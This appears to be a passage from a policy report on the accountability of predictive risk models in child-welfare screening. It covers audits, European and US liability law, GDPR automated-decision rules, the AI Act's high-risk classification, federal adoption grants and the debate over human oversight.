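Secrecy limits what outsiders can count. The Louisville Focal's *Kentucky Conceals Details of 43 Child Deaths Under State Supervision* (2026) reports that a public-records lawsuit revealed that the state had withheld information on these deaths. The newspaper's *Beshear Calls Child Abuse Deaths a 'Tragedy'* (2026) reports that, after Ladd's articles, Governor Andy Beshear called for more money for social workers and a review of the whole system. More staff would let the state accept more reports, but only a count like those described above would show whether it was accepting the right ones.

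### What a public auditor can and cannot establish

Public auditors can demand files that journalists wait years for, and they know how to check records, rules and spending. The New York City Comptroller, whose office is separate from the State Comptroller's, audited MyCity, an online portal for city services. The *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* found that the city had spent $100 million on the portal, managed it poorly and attached a chatbot that gave unreliable answers. An auditor can check a chatbot against the city's published rules in an afternoon, but a prediction about a child can't be checked for two years, and even then the records may never show whether it was right.

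| Subject | What auditors can establish | What they cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Records | That ACS had no logs of its bias tests | What unlogged tests would have shown |
| Rules | That ACS's guidelines did not bind staff | Whether binding rules would have changed any case |
| Spending | What a tool cost and whether it works as promised | Whether the money would have protected more children elsewhere |
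| Accuracy | How often high-ranked children met the recorded outcome | How much abuse nobody reported or confirmed |
| Harm | How many children who died had earlier screened-out reports | Whether an investigation or a review would have saved them |
| Fairness | Whether flags and error rates differ between groups | Whether the difference lies in danger to children or in who gets reported |

Auditors also cannot decide for an agency which kind of fairness to choose. ACS's stated goals in 2019 were an equal impact on all groups and equal error rates. Suppose 8% of the children in one group meet the outcome and 4% in another, and ACS flags 600 of 10,000 in each. If 180 flags are right in both groups, the model finds 22.5% of the children at risk in the first group and 45% in the second. To find the same share of each, it would have to flag more of the first group. Defector reported that the internal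 audit found "substantial variation across race/ethnic groups", which ACS attributes partly to real differences and partly to bias in the system.

Auditors also depend on the agencies they audit to act on their recommendations. The technology office rejected every recommendation on MyCity and changed nothing, according to the New York City Comptroller (2025). The same office is responsible for acting on the State Comptroller's three recommendations on AI.

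The audits in both places did not test accuracy, although in New York auditors could test part of it without the model's code. ACS has scored children since May 2018, and the 24 months have passed for every case it scored before December 2024. Auditors could ask for a list of all children who had a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse in that time, and count how many had been in cases that the unit reviewed. The rest would be the children the model missed, not counting those whose abuse was never discovered.

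## Who is answerable in law

Suppose a hotline model gives a three-year-old girl a low score, a worker screens out the report, and two months later her stepfather breaks her arm. Suppose the model also gives another family a high score because of old records, and investigators question the children at school and find nothing. The girl and the second family's parents might each want to sue the worker, the agency or the company that supplied the model. In both Europe and the United States, the agency is the most likely of the three to be held liable. Courts seldom make individual workers pay damages, and the supplier is the hardest to hold liable. The girl's claim would be much stronger in Europe than in the United States.

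### Human-rights claims in Europe

The European Convention on Human Rights binds every EU country and the United Kingdom. On 10 May 2001 the European Court of Human Rights decided two British cases much like these examples, though neither involved a model. In *Z and Others v the United Kingdom*, a council left four siblings with severely neglectful parents for more than four years after the first reports. The court found a breach of the ban on inhuman treatment because the authorities knew about the neglect and failed to stop it.

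In *T.P. and K.M. v the United Kingdom*, a psychiatrist and a social worker interviewed a four-year-old about sexual abuse and wrongly concluded that she had named her mother's boyfriend. The girl spent about a year away from her mother. The court found a breach of the right to family life, because the authorities had not promptly given the mother the record of the interview or asked a judge whether she should have it.

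In both cases the state had to pay, and no worker did. In cases like the missed child's, the court asks whether the authorities knew, or ought to have known, about the danger. A high score that nobody followed up would help a child prove this, but a low score would be a weak defence if the same file contained a nursery's report of bruises. English councils rarely owe such a child a duty of care in negligence, as the UK Supreme Court confirmed in 2023, so the human-rights claim matters more in England.

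### The data-protection rule on automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives wrongly flagged families another legal route. Under Article 22, people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A country can allow such decisions by law if it adds suitable safeguards, although under the regulation's preamble they should not be applied to children. A child-abuse investigation probably has significant enough effects to qualify, but it is harder to determine whether the decision to open one is "solely" automated. Europe's data-protection authorities hold that human review takes a decision out of that category only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the result and really considers it.

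In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice widened the rule on automated decisions in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company. SCHUFA calculated how likely people were to repay a loan, and banks decided whether to lend. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it. Otherwise, the company could refuse to explain the score because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how the score was calculated. In February 2025 the court added that people subject to such decisions can demand a clear explanation of how the system used their data. A company that claims trade secrets must show the material to the regulator or court, which then decides what to disclose.

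An agency that buys its scores from a supplier is in a similar position to the bank in the SCHUFA case, but its staff may rely on them less. In Allegheny County, staff overrode about a third of the "mandatory" labels. If a European agency had a similar override rate, a court might conclude that the agency's workers made the decisions. The Dutch police model is closer to the SCHUFA case, because its manual made a medium or high score enough by itself for a longer assessment. But police data fall under a separate EU directive with a similar ban on solely automated decisions, and the court did not decide the SCHUFA case under that directive.

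If the score counts as an automated decision, the parents can demand an explanation and a human review. If a worker really made the decision, the parents can normally still ask for their data, including the score, but probably not for an explanation of how the model works. Either way, they can claim compensation from the agency for damage caused by unlawful processing. They can claim from the supplier only if it breached its own duties or went against the agency's instructions. Data-protection law helps the missed child much less, because it does not require anyone to investigate a report.

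These rules may change. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026), a separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still before EU lawmakers in July 2026, after disagreement about its content delayed a vote.

### Whether the AI Act covers these models

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, and child protection is not among them. The European Commission released draft guidelines on the list on 19 May 2026 (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). The table applies their part on Annex III (European Commission, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, 2026) to the kinds of model in the earlier sections.

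| Model | Closest entry in the list | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Police score for a young suspect's risk of reoffending | Risk of offending, 6(d) | High-risk |
| Police score for a child's risk of becoming a crime victim | Risk of being a victim, 6(a) | High-risk |
| Score that ranks families for scarce support | Access to public services, 5(a) | Probably high-risk |
| Social services' score for choosing which reports to investigate | None that clearly fits | Uncertain, probably outside |
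| Search of health records for signs of abuse | None that clearly fits | Probably outside |

The Commission's example of a high-risk system, a score that police calculate for detained young suspects, closely resembles the Dutch model. The Act also bans predicting crime solely from a person's profile, but the Commission does not apply the ban to this example because verifiable facts already link the suspect to an offence. The simple count of earlier suspicions that replaced the Dutch model is probably not an AI system under the Act.

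Whether a risk model used by social services is high-risk under the AI Act depends on whether an investigation gives access to a public service. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) count social services as essential services and treat a system that flags applications for closer examination as high-risk. In Denmark, where a notification often leads to an offer of help, a lawyer could argue that a score influences who gets that help. But the draft concerns services that people apply for or receive, and a family reported by a neighbour has not applied for anything. The Commission notes that its reading is not binding and that only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

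The likely result is hard to justify. The Commission warns that police who rely too much on a victim-risk tool may withhold protection when it wrongly shows a low risk. The same danger arises when a social worker relies too much on a wrongly low score.

### What public bodies must do, and by when

A public body that uses a high-risk system must keep its logs and assign trained staff who have the authority to override it. It must also register its use in an EU database, where entries for police systems go in a section closed to the public. Before first use, it must assess the system's effects on people's fundamental rights and send the result to the regulator. The supplier must design the system so that staff can understand its limits and guard against automation bias. Anyone significantly affected by a decision based on the system's output can demand an explanation of the system's role, even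 if a human made the decision.

That last right would fill the GDPR's gap for wrongly flagged families, but only if the model is on the list. The Act provides for fines and complaints to a regulator, but it does not provide damages for an injured child.

Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. Systems already in service by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A police force that introduced a new model in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before the duties applied.

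A new EU directive on defective products may give the missed child a claim against the model's supplier. It covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and does not require the injured person to prove negligence. But the child would have to show that the model was defective and that the defect caused her injury, while the supplier would blame the worker who screened out the report. The flagged parents could claim only if the investigation had caused a recognised psychological injury or another kind of damage the directive covers.

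### Suing an American agency

Joshua DeShaney was four when his father beat him and left him with severe brain damage. The child-protection agency in Winnebago County, Wisconsin, had received reports about him for two years, and his caseworker had recorded her suspicions. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not require a state to protect a child from a parent unless the child is in the state's custody. Some federal courts make an exception if officials created the danger.

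State law may offer more, but it varies. Pennsylvania protects its counties from negligence claims, with a few exceptions such as vehicle accidents, dangerous buildings and, since 2019, some cases of sexual abuse. If the girl with the broken arm lived in Allegheny County, she probably could not recover damages from the county, whether or not her screener had seen a score.

The flagged parents have firmer constitutional rights, because the state acted against them. They can object to an unlawful search of their home or to the removal of a child without a fair procedure. Individual caseworkers are immune unless they broke clearly established law, and a county is liable only for its own policies and customs. A model could help parents hold the county liable, because a software default that sends every high-scoring family to investigation is county policy, while one screener's misjudgement is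 not. The parents would still have to show that the investigation violated a right, and being investigated is usually not enough. They would also need to learn that there was a score, and Allegheny County does not tell families this.

American courts have ruled against opaque formulas in other public services. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal judge held that Idaho's tool for setting disabled people's care budgets violated their right to due process. But those people were already entitled to care, so the ruling does not easily extend to parents who object to being investigated.

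The supplier has a contract with the agency but not with either family. The agency could sue the supplier if the model failed to meet a standard set in the contract. Such a failure would have been hard to prove in Illinois, where the vendor and the state blamed each other for the errors.

### Disability, race and state rules

The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids state and local agencies to discriminate against disabled people. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act applies the same ban to organisations that receive federal money. Under a federal rule issued in 2024, child-welfare agencies may not act on stereotypes or generalisations about whether a disabled parent can care for a child safely.

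A predictive model generalises from past families, which can put it at odds with disability law. The legal scholars Robyn Powell and Sarah Lorr argue in the ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* that the Allegheny tool relies on disability-related factors that the law disallows. An agency could reply that past treatment helps to predict removal, but the removals themselves may reflect prejudice. In Arizona, the Justice Department found that the child-protection agency had delayed returning a child to a mother with autism and ADHD because of generalised concerns about her disabilities, not anything she had done. No algorithm was involved, and the agency was answerable for its staff's assumptions. A model trained on such decisions would learn to repeat them.

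Most public information about the Justice Department's interest in Allegheny comes from the Associated Press. In a January 2023 AP report carried by the Pittsburgh radio station WESA (2023), the lawyer Robin Frank said she had complained to the department the previous October on behalf of a father with an intellectual disability who was trying to get his daughter back from foster care. Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026) describes the scrutiny and the county's reply that the tool had reduced racial disparities and that staff made the final decisions. The department has not announced any outcome.

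Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2001, private individuals can sue under the main US law against race discrimination in federally funded programmes only for intentional discrimination. Federal agencies could still act against practices that had unequal effects, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered them to give up most such work, and that December the Justice Department repealed its own rules on unequal effects. A Black family in Allegheny could therefore do little under that law with the finding that the tool flags Black children more often.

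Some states have passed general rules on government algorithms. Since 2023, for example, Connecticut has required its agencies to list their AI systems and check them for unlawful discrimination. Older laws on records may affect families more. Many states erase or seal reports that investigators could not confirm, which gives a wrongly flagged family some protection against a higher score next time. The Center for Safe and Stable Futures' *Recognize*, a leaflet on the North Carolina legislature's website, recommends that states keep these records for internal use. That might help workers notice repeated concerns about a child who would otherwise be missed, but wrongly flagged families would lose that protection.

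### The federal push for adoption

Federal policy now favours these tools. In November 2025 the president signed an executive order, *Fostering the Future for American Children and Families* (White House, 2025), which told the health department to expand states' use of predictive analytics. It named uses in recruiting carers, matching children with them and spending federal money. It did not mention hotline screening, and it gives nobody a right that a court can enforce.

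The Administration for Children and Families (ACF) went further in its March 2026 brief, which recommended models for hotline calls, investigations and case reviews. In May, ACF (2026) announced $6 million for pilots, saying that they would advance the executive order and that the tools could flag high-risk cases and divert low-risk families. The White House (2026) listed a new Child Welfare Technology Incubator, whose tools include predictive analytics.

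OFA Peer TA's *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that ten jurisdictions won grants in August, including Texas, Ohio and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. Each gets about $600,000 for a three-year pilot, according to StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*. Some pilots will help sort hotline calls, and others concern foster placements or paperwork. Any state can also ask the federal government to pay half of certain costs of such tools, without waiting for another round of grants.

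ACF's *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026) requires agencies to monitor the model, check whether the threshold suits their area, provide for "clinical overrides" and involve families in design and oversight. These are sensible requirements, and Illinois would have benefited from them. But the notice also bars spending on research related to diversity and equity, so it is unclear whether an agency could use the money to compare error rates by race.

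The Foundation for Research on Equal Opportunity (FREOPP), a think tank, campaigns for wider adoption. *Recognize* (Brodsky, 2026), a paper with the same title as the leaflet, makes its case at length. Brodsky is a FREOPP executive and a former deputy head of Louisiana's child-welfare department, and her paper is advocacy. It calls the Allegheny evaluations independent, although two of the tool's developers co-wrote one of the studies it lists. It also credits Los Angeles County with the 23% fall in deaths and near-deaths that FREOPP has elsewhere attributed to Allegheny, and links to Los Angeles County's own slides. Its framework includes outside review, public reporting and regular bias checks, but gives families no right to see or contest a score.

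### "The final decision rests with the professional"

Supporters of these tools nearly always say that a professional makes the final decision. Alex Adams, who heads ACF, told StateScoop that the funded projects were about "decision support, not decision making". FREOPP's *Predictive Risk Model FAQ* states that trained professionals remain responsible for all decisions, that the agency remains accountable for outcomes, and that outside partners may assist with development and maintenance. It does not mention any duty the supplier might owe to families.

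Saying that a worker makes the final decision has limited legal effect. A risk score can fall outside the GDPR's rule on automated decisions only if the worker really decides, and the family then loses its best claim to an explanation. The Commission writes that a supplier cannot take a system out of the AI Act's high-risk category simply by adding a requirement for human involvement. The Act exempts only systems that do narrow or preparatory tasks, and never those that profile people, as these models do. In American law, the statement shows who made the decision but gives the worker no extra immunity, and the agency remains answerable for choosing a tool that discriminates.

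Critics think the phrase mainly protects the agencies and companies behind the tool. In a 2022 article, Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people mostly cannot do the checking these policies expect, so the policies make flawed tools look safe and shift blame to front-line staff. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

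The cases in earlier sections support much of this. Some Douglas County workers did not know which records their model used, and caseworkers in the Danish trial could not know that the formula ignored neglect. If a worker screens out a family with a score of 19 and a child is hurt, the file contains the worker's name but not the names of the people who chose the proxy outcome and the threshold.

Defenders reply that without the tool, agencies would still have to screen reports and would still make errors. ACF's grant notice describes professional judgement alone as prone to error, particularly where caseloads are large and turnover is high. Kentucky's screeners, working without a predictive model, turned away reports about children who later died. A worker without a score may also be blamed for missing information she had no access to, such as another department's records.

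That reply is a good reason not to assume that families would be safer without the tool, but it does not explain why the screener should answer for decisions that others built into the tool. An agency could address this by making a named senior official responsible for the threshold and the published error rates, and by buying only models that its own auditors and the courts can examine. An inquiry into the girl's injury could then ask the screener why she screened out the report, given what she could see that day, and ask the official why a child like this one had a low score.
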